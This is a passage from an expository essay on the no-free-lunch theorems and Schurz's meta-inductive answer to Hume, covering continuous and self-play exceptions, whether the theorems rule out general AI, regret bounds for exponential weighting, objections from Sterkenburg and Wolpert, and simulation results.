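*Continuous Lunches Are Not Free* (Vose, 2015) attributes the apparent exception to the requirement that functions be measurable, a mild regularity condition needed to define their averages and probabilities. Arbitrarily shuffling the points of a continuum can turn a measurable function into one that isn't. Vose proves that a class of measurable functions on the interval from 0 to 1 can be closed under all such shuffles only if each function is constant except on a set of total length zero. Vose considers the requirement artificial and cites earlier work with Jonathan Rowe and Alden Wright that extends the theorem to arbitrary domains. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the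 Continuum* (Alabert, Caballero and colleagues, 2014) relates the finite and continuous cases and needs fewer assumptions than Auger and Teytaud's treatment.

Toussaint concludes that the answer depends on which distributions over functions one considers mathematically sound. The answer matters little in practice. A continuous curve can pass through any finite set of readings and still have any value at the next point, however close, so continuity alone doesn't tell a searcher where to look. *From Performance to Understanding* (van Stein, Kononova and Bäck, 2025) accepts that continuity breaks the theorem's assumptions but finds this of limited value because the class of continuous functions is so broad. Stronger assumptions help more. If a function has a slope at each point, for instance, the slope predicts nearby values and shows which way is downhill.

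### Self-play

In self-play, some algorithms outperform others on average even when every function is equally likely. A program trains by playing both sides of a game, then produces a champion to face an opponent. Wolpert and Macready's *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* scores the champion by its worst result across all the opponent's possible replies.

A small game shows why this changes the outcome. The champion has two possible moves, and the opponent has two replies to each. Each of the four combinations is a win or a loss for the champion, so there are 16 possible games. Before choosing the champion's move, a program can test two combinations. One program tests the first move against both replies, keeps it if it wins both times, and otherwise switches to the second. It chooses an unbeatable move in all 7 games that have one. Another program tests each move against one reply and picks a move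 that won. It chooses an unbeatable move in only 6 games.

Both programs get the same spread of wins and losses in training, as the original theorem requires. But their scores also depend on combinations they may never have tried, and the original theorem covers only scores based entirely on the training results. Wolpert and Macready describe a general way to exploit this. Once a program has found the worst result of one move, it can stop testing any other move that has already done worse against a single reply. They find that this saves effort whatever the payoffs are. Biological coevolution usually has no champion that must face a later opponent, and they argue that all programs again perform equally well on average in that setting.

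Algorithms can also perform equally on average in games if the goal is changed. *No Free Lunch Theorem and Black-Box Complexity Analysis for Adversarial Optimisation* (Lehre and Lin, 2024) considers games where one player's gain is the other's loss and exactly one pair of moves is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player would do better by changing moves alone. It measures performance by the number of queries an algorithm makes before it first tries either player's equilibrium move. If the class of games is closed under shuffling each player's moves, this number is the same on average for all algorithms. So the exception for self-play depends on how one defines success and doesn't extend to every game with an opponent.

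### A computer test from 2026

Sroka (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, checked the theorem on all 16 functions that assign a 0 or 1 to four points, using all 24 orders in which a searcher can visit the points. Sroka counted how many points a searcher had to check in each order to find a 0, counting four for the function that has none. Every order required exactly 30 checks in total across the 16 functions.

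Sroka then built new benchmarks from sums and differences of these functions and reports that the theorem fails on them. The evidence doesn't support this. For example, adding (0, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1) gives (1, 0, 1, 1), which was already among the 16. For one visiting order, Sroka reports four looks for the original function but only three for the identical sum. Three is the total of the looks for the two parts, one and two, so Sroka seems to have combined old search results rather than run new searches. The main statistical test also compares average scores between benchmarks, but one benchmark can be harder than another even when all search orders tie on both.

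The study also sampled functions on larger domains and gave each order four looks. In the smallest of these domains, the best and worst orders differed by more than 18% on functions with roughly equal numbers of 0s and 1s. Shuffling doesn't change those numbers, so this class is closed under shuffling, and the orders must tie when averaged over the whole class. The gap presumably reflects the sample, which had only about 17 functions of this type. Sroka used just three functions for the largest domain. The enumeration cleanly confirms the theorem, but the rest of the study is not good evidence of exceptions to it.

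### Do the theorems rule out general AI?

The simplest argument against general AI is that no method can do well on every function. Goldfeder and colleagues use it against definitions of general intelligence that cover everything computable, but they also make a stronger argument, that an algorithm does well only by fitting the problems it faces. A network has finite resources to divide among its tasks, and training on one task can make it worse at another, which researchers call negative transfer. A single system that predicts protein structures and folds laundry should therefore do worse at each task than a specialist. They cite AlphaFold, which made dramatic gains in predicting protein structures with training and architecture designed for that task. They add that planning in arbitrary environments is intractable in the worst case, so a useful planner must restrict the environments it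 handles.

This version is harder to dismiss because it concerns tasks that people want done, but only its first step comes from the no-free-lunch theorems. They imply that one method's gains and losses relative to another cancel out over all functions. The losses can still fall entirely on functions that nobody cares about.

The 19-number example shows both the strength and the weakness of the argument. Suppose one learner fits straight lines and another fits polynomials of degree two or less (all mod 19). Given three examples, the second learner gets all 6,859 such polynomials right, including all 361 straight lines. It matches the specialist on every line and also handles many curves, but it does worse on some of the other $2 \times 10^{24}$ or so functions. The specialist needs only two examples to identify a line. So a broader learner can need more data than a specialist and still be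 as accurate in the end, and how much more it needs depends on what the tasks have in common.

Whether real tasks interfere with each other is an empirical question. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, and that a combined system could match a specialist if it "internally recovers specialization", for example by routing each query to a dedicated part of the network. Such a network would still be a single system that can both predict protein structures and fold laundry. They also propose a very broad goal for the field, which is a system that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They refuse to call this system general, but many people who use the word would accept it as general.

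A good reply to the theorems is that general intelligence needs to work only in structured worlds. AISafety.info, a website that publishes introductions to AI safety, argues that an AI has to perform well only in our universe, whose laws are far from random. Hassabis's reply that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, which Goldfeder and colleagues also attribute to Elon Musk, is weaker. Like the claim that neural networks are universal approximators, it concerns what a system can represent rather than what it would learn from limited data.

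*The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* describes a hypothetical AI that prints a brilliant scientific paper every few minutes, in every field. Such a system would be compatible with the theorems, because inventing technology is very different from guessing the results of dice rolls. A commenter there points out that any predictor, including this AI, would still fail on a sequence in which each bit is the one it considers less likely. The example refutes the claim that the theorems forbid general AI, but it doesn't show that anyone can build one, or how much of the world's structure a single learner can exploit.

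David Dalrymple, an alignment researcher quoted by AISafety.info, draws almost the opposite conclusion from the theorems. If we judge methods by their worst case over all functions, the problem is "so easy it's trivial", because brute force is already optimal. In the worst case, any method needs a million checks to find a single 1 among a million points, and checking the points in order never takes more. Dalrymple argues that making progress requires looking at average performance instead, which is harder and requires some view of which problems are likely. AISafety.info adds that extreme specialization also makes problems easy, since a program that plays perfect tic-tac-toe is trivial to write, and places the most difficult problems in AI between the two extremes.

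## Meta-induction: weighting predictors by their track record

The main theorem about meta-induction compares a predictor that weights methods by their track record with the best of those methods on the same sequence of events. The theorem holds for every sequence, so it doesn't require averaging over worlds or assuming which worlds are likely.

The mathematics comes from a branch of machine learning called prediction with expert advice, where an "expert" is any source of predictions, even a bad one. Vovk published a general method for combining experts' predictions in 1990, and Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth developed a voting method called weighted majority. In *How to Use Expert Advice*, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues studied algorithms that predict a string of bits without assuming anything about where the bits come from, and compared their expected number of mistakes with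 the best expert's. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz applied results of this kind to Hume's problem in *The Meta-inductivist's Winning Strategy in the Prediction Game* (2008).

### The prediction game

Schurz sets up the problem as a game with infinitely many rounds. Each round ends with an event, represented by a number between 0 and 1. In a game about the weather, 1 could mean a rainy day and 0 a dry one. Before the event, every method in the **candidate pool** produces a prediction between 0 and 1, such as 0.7 for a 70% chance of rain. The meta-inductivist sees these predictions and then makes its own.

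Losses run from 0 (perfect) to 1 (as bad as possible). A method's score for a round is 1 minus its loss, and its success rate is its average score so far. The meta-inductivist's **regret** is the best method's score minus the meta-inductivist's, either in total or averaged per round.

A method is **accessible** if the meta-inductivist can obtain its predictions and its past record. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, calls access internal if one can carry out the method oneself, as with a statistical formula, and external if one only hears the predictions, without knowing where they come from. The theorem requires only external access, so the pool could include a clairvoyant.

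The loss function has to be convex, which means the loss of a weighted average of predictions is never more than the weighted average of their losses. Suppose one forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.6, another gives it 1, and the day stays dry. With squared loss they lose 0.36 and 1, or 0.68 on average. Someone who predicted the average, 0.8, would lose 0.64. Absolute loss, the distance between prediction and event, is also convex, but averaging gains nothing in this example because the loss is 0.8 either way.

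### Imitate-the-best and deceivers

The simplest meta-inductive method, imitate-the-best, copies whichever method has the highest success rate so far. It works well if one method eventually takes a permanent lead. Ortner (2022) notes in *Adaptive Algorithms for Meta-Induction* that it also does very well when the methods' losses are independent draws from fixed distributions. In that case, its total regret stays below a constant however long the game lasts, and it outperforms many of the more elaborate methods.

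Imitate-the-best, which copies the predictor with the best record so far, fails against deceivers. A deceiver predicts correctly except when the meta-inductivist copies it. Suppose the pool consists of ten deceivers that predict either "rain" or "dry", and imitate-the-best breaks ties by list order. In round 1 it copies the first deceiver, which is wrong while the other nine are right. The first deceiver now trails, so in round 2 imitate-the-best copies the second, which is then wrong. After ten rounds, each deceiver has a success rate of 90%, imitate-the-best has a success rate of zero, and the cycle starts again.

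A predictor can be a deceiver without intending to deceive. Schurz (2020), in *Metainduction*, gives the example of a stock market bubble, where the share that has risen fastest may be about to fall just when an investor who follows the leader buys it. Schurz also shows that every method that copies one favorite at a time has this weakness. Averaging the predictions helps. If the meta-inductivist gave all ten deceivers equal weight, nine would be right in each round and one wrong, so the average would be off by 0.1. With absolute loss, that is a success rate of 90%, the same as each deceiver's.

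Equal weights ignore the track record, though, and using success rates as weights doesn't work either. Suppose one method is always right and another is right half the time. Their weights are 1 and 0.5, so the worse method always keeps a third of the total weight. Whenever that method is wrong, the average is off by 1/3. The regret per round therefore settles at 1/6 instead of falling to zero.

### Exponential weights

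Schurz bases each method's weight on its "attractivity", which is its total score minus the meta-inductivist's. This is positive if the meta-inductivist would have scored higher by following that method. In the simplest version, a method's weight equals its attractivity, or zero if that is negative. With $m$ methods and $n$ rounds, the regret per round is then at most $\sqrt{m/n}$.

A version with exponential weights has a much better bound. After $n$ rounds it works as follows:

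1. Add up the scores of each method $M_i$ to get its total, $S_n(M_i)$.
2. Give the method the weight $w_n(M_i) = e^{\eta S_n(M_i)}$, where $\eta = \sqrt{8\ln(m)/(n+1)}$.
3. Predict the weighted average,

$$\text{pred}_{n+1} = \frac{\sum_i w_n(M_i)\,\text{pred}_{n+1}(M_i)}{\sum_i w_n(M_i)}.$$

Using attractivity instead of the total score in the exponent would give the same prediction, because subtracting the meta-inductivist's own score would multiply every weight by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are normalized.

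The learning rate $\eta$ controls how strongly the weights respond to differences in success. Suppose that after 100 rounds with ten methods, one method has 80 points and another has 70. Then $\eta$ is about 0.43, and the first method has about 72 times the weight of the second. If both keep the same success rates until round 10,000, $\eta$ falls to about 0.043, but the gap grows to 1,000 points and the ratio of the weights exceeds $10^{18}$. So when one method stays clearly ahead, the meta-inductivist ends up predicting almost exactly as imitate-the-best would. The weaker method's weight never reaches zero, however, and can recover if the method's record improves.

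### Why the regret shrinks

The proof is simplest when the meta-inductivist knows $n$ in advance and can keep $\eta$ fixed. Using losses instead of scores is convenient and leaves the predictions unchanged, because a method's total loss is $n$ minus its total score. Let $L_i$ be the total loss of method $i$, $L_*$ that of the best method and $L_{\text{MI}}$ that of the meta-inductivist. The proof tracks the sum of the weights, $W = \sum_i e^{-\eta L_i}$.

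At the start every loss is zero, so $W = m$. At the end $W$ is at least $e^{-\eta L_*}$, because the best method's weight is part of the sum. A good method in the pool therefore limits how far $W$ can fall.

But $W$ must fall whenever the meta-inductivist does badly. In each round, a method with loss $\ell_i$ has its weight multiplied by $e^{-\eta \ell_i}$, so $W$ is multiplied by the weighted average of these factors. A standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma says that this average is at most $e^{-\eta\bar\ell + \eta^2/8}$, where $\bar\ell$ is the weighted average of the losses. By convexity, the meta-inductivist's loss is no more than $\bar\ell$. Over $n$ rounds, then,

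$$e^{-\eta L_*} \le W \le m\, e^{-\eta L_{\text{MI}} + n\eta^2/8}.$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$L_{\text{MI}} - L_* \le \frac{\ln m}{\eta} + \frac{\eta n}{8}.$$

The first term accounts for the regret from starting with equal weights, without knowing which of the $m$ methods will be best. The second accounts for the regret from reacting to fluctuations in single rounds. A larger $\eta$ reduces the first term and increases the second. The two are equal when $\eta = \sqrt{8\ln(m)/n}$, and the total regret is then at most $\sqrt{n\ln(m)/2}$, the bound Ortner reports for a game of known length.

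Usually nobody knows how long the game will last, which is why Schurz's $\eta$ shrinks as the rounds go by. A longer proof shows that this roughly doubles the bound. The regret per round is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}} + \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{8}} \;\le\; 1.77\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{n}}.$$

As Schurz explains, the constant 1.77 is $\sqrt2 + \sqrt{1/8}$, rounded up. The table gives the bound for pools and games of different sizes.

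| Rounds | 10 methods | 1,000 methods | 1,000,000 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 0.027 | 0.047 | 0.066 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0027 | 0.0047 | 0.0066 |

If the best of ten methods has a success rate of 90% after 10,000 rounds, the meta-inductivist's success rate is at least 87.3%. With a million methods, the guaranteed rate is still 83.4%. The simpler weights would guarantee nothing for a pool that large, since $\sqrt{m/n}$ would be 10 and regret per round cannot exceed 1. The number of rounds affects the bound more than the number of methods does. Halving the bound takes four times as many rounds, and with a million methods the bound is above 1, and so guarantees nothing, for the first 43 rounds.

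Sterkenburg points out in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* that no method can improve on $\sqrt{\ln(m)/n}$ by more than a constant factor for bounded convex losses in general. For some losses, including squared error, a related method does much better, keeping its total regret below a constant. The clearest case is logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a method gave to what happened. For this loss, exponential weights with $\eta = 1$ are the same as Bayes' rule with a uniform prior over the $m$ methods in the pool, not over all possible sequences. The mixture gives any sequence at least $1/m$ of the probability that the best method gave it, so the total regret is at most $\ln m$, or about 2.3 with ten methods. If a method starts with weight $w$ instead of $1/m$, the regret relative to it is at most $\ln(1/w)$.

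### Yes-or-no predictions

A meta-inductivist that has to answer yes or no cannot average the methods' predictions. Schurz proves that no single predictor can then match the best method in every world. The proof uses one method that always predicts yes and another that always predicts no. If each event is the opposite of what the predictor predicted, the predictor is always wrong, while at any time at least one of the two constant methods has been right at least half the time. The predictor's regret therefore always averages at least 1/2 per round.

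This also applies to weighted majority, which gives the answer with more total weight. Its mistake bound allows about twice as many mistakes as the best method makes, plus a term that grows with $\ln m$. Ortner states, and Schurz repeats, that the right setting reduces its total regret to the order of $\sqrt{n\ln m}$. But the two constant methods are a counterexample to this claim for any rule that answers yes or no without randomizing.

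The usual solution is to randomize. If the methods that predict yes have 73% of the weight, the meta-inductivist predicts yes with probability 0.73. The earlier bound then holds for any loss function, even a non-convex one, but only for the expected success rate and only if the events are independent of the random choice. A demon who could see the result of that choice would still make every prediction wrong. Schurz finds the independence requirement unacceptable because an answer to Hume also has to cover worlds with such a demon.

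Schurz's own solution is a group of $k$ meta-inductivists who split their answers. In the same situation, seven members of a group of ten would say yes and three would say no. The group's average success satisfies the earlier bound with an extra $1/(2k)$ for rounding, which is 0.05 for ten members and 0.005 for a hundred. This guarantee holds even against a demon, but it covers only the group's average, so an individual member can rely on it only if the members share their success. Sterkenburg considers the group an imperfect imitation of a single predictor who announces 0.73. That seems right for forecasts, but a decision such as whether to evacuate a town has to be yes or no.

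### Growing pools and choices of action

The pool may also grow as people invent new methods. A new method has no record for the earlier rounds, which may have been harder or easier than the later ones. Schurz uses an idea from Chernov and Vovk and credits the new method with the meta-inductivist's success in those earlier rounds. The same bound then holds, with $m$ as the current size of the pool. If there are $n^2$ methods after $n$ rounds, the bound is 0.076 at round 10,000 and keeps falling.

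Schurz states the condition for the regret to vanish as $m(n)/e^n \to 0$, which is too weak. A pool that doubles every round satisfies it, but the bound then stays at about 1.47 and guarantees nothing. The bound shrinks to zero only if $\ln m(n)/n$ does.

Meta-induction can also be used to choose actions, since choosing an action amounts to predicting that it will do best. If the chooser learns how every option would have turned out, the original bound applies. Often the chooser learns only the result of the option they took, as when someone tries one restaurant each evening, which machine-learning researchers call a multi-armed bandit problem. The chooser must then give every option some chance of being picked, whatever its record, or they might never discover that a neglected one is better.

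Schurz describes the resulting increase in regret as slight, which is fair when there are few options. In a version that competes with strategies allowed to switch actions up to $s$ times, the total regret is of order $\sqrt{s\,m\,n\log(mn)}$. This bound grows with the square root of the number of options, whereas the earlier one grows only with the square root of that number's logarithm. With a million options and one switch, the new bound guarantees nothing until after tens of millions of rounds.

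### What the guarantee is relative to

The theorem limits only the gap between the meta-inductivist and the best method in the pool. If every method in the pool has a success rate of 50%, the meta-inductivist may do no better. Schurz accepts this and says that a method can be the best available even in a world where nothing predicts well. He recommends using meta-induction on top of the best methods one can find. Adding a promising method weakens the guarantee very little, since an eleventh method raises the bound at round 10,000 only from 0.0269 to 0.0274.

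Schurz restricts the claim to accessible methods because every method fails in some world that another method predicts perfectly. If that other method is accessible, the meta-inductivist will come to follow it, and if it isn't, Schurz argues that it is irrelevant to what anyone should do.

The meta-inductivist's predictions depend heavily on which methods are in the pool. In the 19-number example, suppose the pool contains one method that predicts with $f_1$ and another that uses $f_2$. Both were right at 4, 8 and 11, so they have equal weights, and the meta-inductivist predicts 4.5 at 0, halfway between their answers of 0 and 9. The weighting does not favor the straight line, and it will shift toward whichever method turns out to be right only after more values come in.

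### The two-step case for ordinary induction

Schurz's answer to Hume refines an argument by Hans Reichenbach, who compared induction to an operation on a gravely ill patient. The doctor can't promise that it will work, but knows that if anything can save the patient, the operation will. Reichenbach argued that induction will succeed if nature is uniform, and that no method will succeed if it isn't. The second claim is false, because a clairvoyant could predict events that follow no pattern. Reichenbach replied that we could use induction to recognize the clairvoyant's good record, but he never turned this reply into a precise method.

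Schurz does this by separating object-induction, which projects patterns in events, from meta-induction, which applies induction to the success of methods. Expecting the sun to rise because it always has is object-induction. The first step of his argument is a priori because the regret bound holds in every possible world. This gives us a reason to use meta-induction without assuming anything about the future, although Wolpert disputes how much the bound achieves.

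The second step is empirical. Inductive methods have so far been more successful than alternatives such as divination, so meta-induction currently favors them, and people are justified in relying on them. The same argument would support clairvoyance if clairvoyants had the better record. The argument appeals to past success, as the circular defense of induction did, but a theorem now connects past success to present choice.

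### Objections and replies

Sterkenburg thinks the argument largely works, but only with a stronger empirical premise. The method with the largest weight can still be outweighed by the others combined. Suppose that after 100 rounds science leads each of nine rivals by two points. It has only about a fifth of the total weight, and if the rivals agree, the meta-inductivist's prediction will be closer to theirs. The argument therefore requires science to have been so much more successful than its rivals that the meta-inductivist's predictions nearly match those of science. Sterkenburg leaves open whether science has been that successful.

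Optimality relative to a pool of methods justifies a prediction only if the pool properly represents the methods one could have used. Sterkenburg (2019) argues that Schurz needs a form of optimality that allows for an expanding pool. Schurz replies that human minds are finite, so the pool is finite at any time, and that the theorem for growing pools covers methods added later.

That reply answers the technical point, but the guarantee is weaker for methods that join late than the bound suggests. Suppose one of ten methods joined at round 9,000. At round 10,000 the bound allows a total regret of nearly 270 points relative to it, all of which could come from the 1,000 rounds since it joined, or about 0.27 per round. A much better new method could therefore stay far ahead for a long time before the guarantee became useful.

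Sterkenburg also objects that the argument justifies following induction only for now, since its record could deteriorate. Schurz accepts that the justification depends on present evidence, but says the same is true of any scientific theory. He regards the objection as a real challenge if it means that the argument covers only the next event. He responds by extending the game to predictions about distant events, so that methods can earn a record on those as well. He concedes that this can't support laws meant to hold forever.

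Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, argues that the justification for meta-induction doesn't transfer to ordinary induction, even for predicting the next event. Their agreement at one moment is not enough, just as a coin flip that happens to agree with careful scientific reasoning doesn't justify flipping coins. Meta-induction succeeds because it can draw on methods that work, whereas ordinary induction succeeds, if it does, because the world has regularities. This argument is convincing against the claim that induction is a good method in general. It matters less to someone who only needs a prediction for tomorrow, because they can follow meta-induction directly.

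Goodman's grue problem is harder to answer. Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, considers methods that have agreed with induction in every round so far but will depart from it in some future round. Their records are identical to induction's, so meta-induction gives them the same weight. Schurz has proposed excluding such methods from the pool because they are algorithmically more complex, but Bakshi objects that a preference for simple methods is itself an inductive assumption.

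Schurz also replies mathematically, with a variant of exponential weighting that tracks only a few base methods. In the long run, it does nearly as well as any method that switches among them, provided that the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of rounds. It can handle a world where emeralds turn blue, without a separate record for every possible date. But Schurz assumes that the base methods use ordinary terms such as "green", and the theorem would also hold for base methods that use "grue". The preference for "green" therefore has to come from whoever chooses the base methods, and Schurz says that the choice of language needs a separate solution.

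## How both results can be true

The no-free-lunch theorems compare the average scores of different methods over all possible worlds. The guarantee for meta-induction compares its score with the best score in the candidate pool, one world at a time. A three-round game is small enough to check both results in full.

### Eight sequences and two experts

Each event is 0 or 1, so there are eight possible sequences of three events. The pool contains two experts, "always 0" and "always 1". Imitate-the-best copies whichever has been right more often, and copies "always 0" when they are tied, as they are in the first round. The table gives the number of correct predictions on each sequence and the regret relative to the better expert.

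| Sequence | "Always 0" | "Always 1" | Imitate-the-best | Regret of "always 1" | Regret of imitate-the-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 001 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 010 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 011 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 110 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 111 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 6 |

On the sequence 101, for example, imitate-the-best starts with 0 and is wrong. "Always 1" now leads, so imitate-the-best predicts 1 and is wrong again. The experts are then tied, so it goes back to 0 and is wrong a third time.

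Every method gets 12 of the 24 predictions right, as the no-free-lunch theorem requires. Each gets all three predictions right on one sequence, two right on three sequences, one right on three, and none right on one. Total regret is also the same for every method, because the better expert's scores add up to 18 regardless of the method. But the worst regret on any sequence is 3 for "always 1" and only 2 for imitate-the-best.

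Both results can be true because the methods do well and badly on different sequences. Imitate-the-best beats "always 1" by three on 000 and never loses to it by more than two. "Always 1" offsets this larger margin by winning on four sequences and losing on only three.

A predictor that can announce probabilities does better still in the worst case. Suppose its loss is the distance between its prediction and the event. It starts by predicting 0.5, then gives the first event a 75% chance of happening again. If the first two events agree, it predicts a third with certainty, and otherwise it goes back to 0.5. It scores 2.25 on 000 and 111 and 1.25 on the other six sequences, which again adds up to 12. Its regret is 0.75 on every sequence. No method can have a smaller worst regret, because every method's average regret is 0.75 and the worst case can't be better than the average. So the no-free-lunch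 theorem also limits how good a regret guarantee can be.

In a game of 100 rounds with the same two experts, the better expert gets about 54 right on average over all sequences. Every prediction method averages 50, so they all have an average regret of about 4. Exponential weights keep regret below 5.9 on every sequence, but regret can reach 50 with imitate-the-best and 100 with "always 1".

### Wolpert's case against a general justification

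Wolpert accepts the regret bounds and attributes them to head-to-head advantages, which the no-free-lunch theorems permit. But he doubts that these advantages help anyone choose a method, and argues that they give no reason to prefer one method to another under conventional Bayesian decision theory.

A Bayesian chooses the method with the highest expected score under their prior, and can calculate each expected score separately. If all eight sequences are equally likely, imitate-the-best and "always 1" both have an expected score of 1.5. If only 101 and 111 are possible, and equally likely, the expected score is 2.5 for "always 1" and 1 for imitate-the-best. The large regret of "always 1" on 000 is then irrelevant. Regret also depends on which other methods are in the pool. If "always 0" were removed, "always 1" would have no regret on any sequence, though its predictions would be no better.

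Wolpert seems right about this. Keeping the worst regret small is a sensible policy for someone who has no idea which sequences are likely, but the theorem doesn't require anyone to adopt it.

His other main argument concerns cross-validation and anti-cross-validation, which again choose between predicting the majority output and predicting the minority one. Suppose the four training outputs are 1, 1, 1 and 0. When each case is held out in turn, the majority predictor is wrong only about the 0, and the minority predictor is wrong about all three 1s. Cross-validation therefore chooses the majority predictor and guesses 1 for every unseen input, while anti-cross-validation chooses the minority predictor and guesses 0. If two of six unseen inputs have the output 1, cross-validation has an error rate of 4/6 and anti-cross-validation has one of 2/6.

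These error rates add up to one for any target, unless the two predictors tie on the held-out data and both selectors pick the same one. Without such ties, the expected errors also add up to one under any prior. Cross-validation beats chance under some priors, so by the no-free-lunch theorem it must do worse than chance under others. Under those priors, the perverse selector beats chance. Wolpert concludes that no such method is guaranteed to succeed in every case where some method does.

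He also doubts that the guarantees say much about real science, where researchers consider only a few theories and seldom switch between them. Having few theories tightens the bound, so the infrequent switching matters more. If a field updates its weights once every 100 observations, each block of 100 counts as a single round, and the bound on regret per observation becomes ten times as large.

### Schurz's reply

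In his 2023 reply, Schurz argues that the theorems depend on a uniform prior even when nobody states one. Dividing a total score of 12 by eight sequences is the same as calculating the expected score when each sequence has a probability of 1/8. Averaging over all priors gives the same result, because the average prior also gives each sequence a probability of 1/8.

Schurz illustrates this with a single unknown chance $p$ that an event is 1. If all values of $p$ are equally likely, the expected chance is

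$$\int_0^1 p\,dp = \frac{1}{2}.$$

This works for one event but not for a sequence of events that share the same $p$. The sequences 000 and 111 would each have a probability of 1/4, and the other six 1/12 each. After two 0s, the chance of a third would be 3/4, so this prior supports learning from experience. His conclusion still holds for Wolpert's theorem, which averages over all priors on whole sequences.

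The prior in that example is called frequency-uniform because it makes every possible number of 1s equally likely, whereas the state-uniform prior in the no-free-lunch theorems makes every sequence equally likely. Under the frequency-uniform prior, imitate-the-best has an expected score of about 1.83 in the three-round game, while "always 1" still has 1.5.

Wolpert attributes the frequency-uniform prior to Schurz and objects that it conflicts with statistical physics. When magnetic spins can each point up or down, physicists give equal weight to every pattern of spins, so nearly all the probability falls on patterns with about half the spins up. Schurz denies ever endorsing the frequency-uniform prior, which he ascribes to followers of Laplace. He holds that meta-induction isn't tied to any prior, and that a candidate pool can include forecasters with both kinds. The regret bound supports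 this, since it doesn't involve a prior.

Schurz adds that the physics concerns objective probabilities, whereas his priors are degrees of belief held before any evidence. This is a good answer because physicists learned from experiments that equal weights suit these systems, so no one can use the success of those weights to decide what to believe before the first experiment.

Schurz uses infinite sequences to explain how the two results fit together in the long run. Under the state-uniform prior, the next event is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever has happened so far. The chance that a given yes-or-no method is right at least 60% of the time is about 25% after 20 rounds, 3% after 100 and less than one in a billion after 1,000. In the limit, the worlds where any method keeps beating chance have probability zero, unless the method has access to the future. Meta-induction can therefore outperform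 an inferior method in uncountably many worlds without raising its average. He argues that nobody should rule those worlds out in advance, since they are the only ones where intelligent prediction could work.

Schurz accepts Wolpert's observation about anti-cross-validation but says it describes a "tournament", in which the competing selectors can't see each other's predictions. The optimality theorem covers only methods whose predictions the meta-inductivist can see. Suppose that over 10,000 problems anti-cross-validation is right two-thirds of the time and cross-validation one-third. A meta-inductivist with exponential weights and access to both would have a success rate of at least 65%.

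This deals with the example, but some rival always remains outside the pool. On the sequence 101, a predictor that did the opposite of imitate-the-best would be right three times, which is better than either expert. One could add that predictor to the pool, but the meta-inductivist using the larger pool would have its own opposite. So Wolpert is right that no method succeeds in every case where some method does, and Schurz's theorem doesn't imply otherwise.

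Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, reaches a similar conclusion without averaging over sequences. No approach to learning patterns in infinite binary sequences dominates all the others. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe these results, every computable learner has an "evil twin" that performs well only where the original doesn't. Every learner also has a rival that performs well in all the same cases and in some others. Some learners are therefore better than others, but none is best, which is hard to reconcile with the slogan that all algorithms are equivalent.

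### Simulations over all sequences of 20 events

The long-run argument doesn't help much with short games, where the state-uniform prior gives every sequence some probability and meta-induction has noticeable regret. In *A Priori Advantages of Meta-Induction and the No Free Lunch Theorem*, Schurz and Thorn (2017) therefore ran several methods on every binary sequence of 20 events, more than a million in all.

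The pool had three methods. One predicted whichever event had been more common so far, one predicted the less common event, and one always predicted 0.5. Two meta-inductive methods, imitate-the-best and the simplest form of attractivity weighting, used this pool.

| Method | Average score, all sequences equally likely | Sequences with a score below 8 | Sequences with a score above 15 | Average score, all frequencies equally likely |
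|---|---|---|---|---|
| More common event | 10 | 13.7% | 0.8% | 13.30 |
| Less common event | 10 | 14.9% | 0% | 6.70 |
| Always 0.5 | 10 | 0% | 0% | 10 |
| Imitate-the-best | 10 | 13.2% | 0.7% | 12.74 |
| Attractivity weights | 10 | 0% | 0.7% | 12.73 |

The averages in the second column are equal, as the theorem requires, but the spreads are very different. Attractivity weighting never scores below 8 and still does nearly as well as the majority method on highly regular sequences. Schurz and Thorn describe this as the best of both worlds, apart from a small regret. That regret is quite common, since the method scores less than 10, and so does worse than the cautious method, on 60% of sequences.

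Induction can also do worse than its opposite. When between 40% and 60% of the events are 1s, the majority method averages 8.8 and the minority method 11.2. Such balanced sequences are by far the most common, but the majority method makes up the difference on the rarer sequences where one event predominates.

Schurz and Thorn argue that what matters is scoring highly in regular environments and avoiding heavy losses in irregular ones. A Bayesian with a state-uniform prior who simply adds up the scores would value neither aim. If heavy losses are especially harmful, this Bayesian should prefer to always predict 0.5, which gives the same score on every sequence. Meta-induction is more attractive than always predicting 0.5 only if regular sequences deserve extra weight.

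In a later paper, *Escaping the No Free Lunch Theorem*, Schurz and Thorn (2024) come close to conceding this. They also tested exponential weights with a squared loss, which penalizes large errors more heavily. Under the state-uniform prior, which makes all sequences equally likely, always predicting 0.5 had the best average and exponential weights came second. They then adjusted the prior to mildly favor regular sequences. Ten 1s in 20 events are 184,756 times as likely as no 1s under the state-uniform prior, but only about 21 times as likely under the adjusted prior. With the adjusted prior, exponential weights had the highest average, closely followed by always predicting 0.5.

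They also applied the methods to forecasts of 1,514 Australian football matches by the 31 most active players in a tipping competition. With absolute loss, the best player had a success rate of 61.7%. Imitate-the-best reached 61.3%, attractivity weights 61.0% and exponential weights 60.6%. Squared loss reversed the order of the three meta-inductive methods. The general bound for exponential weights allowed a gap of about eight percentage points from the best player, so it was very pessimistic here. Imitate-the-best did well despite having no such guarantee, presumably because the players had no reason to deceive it.

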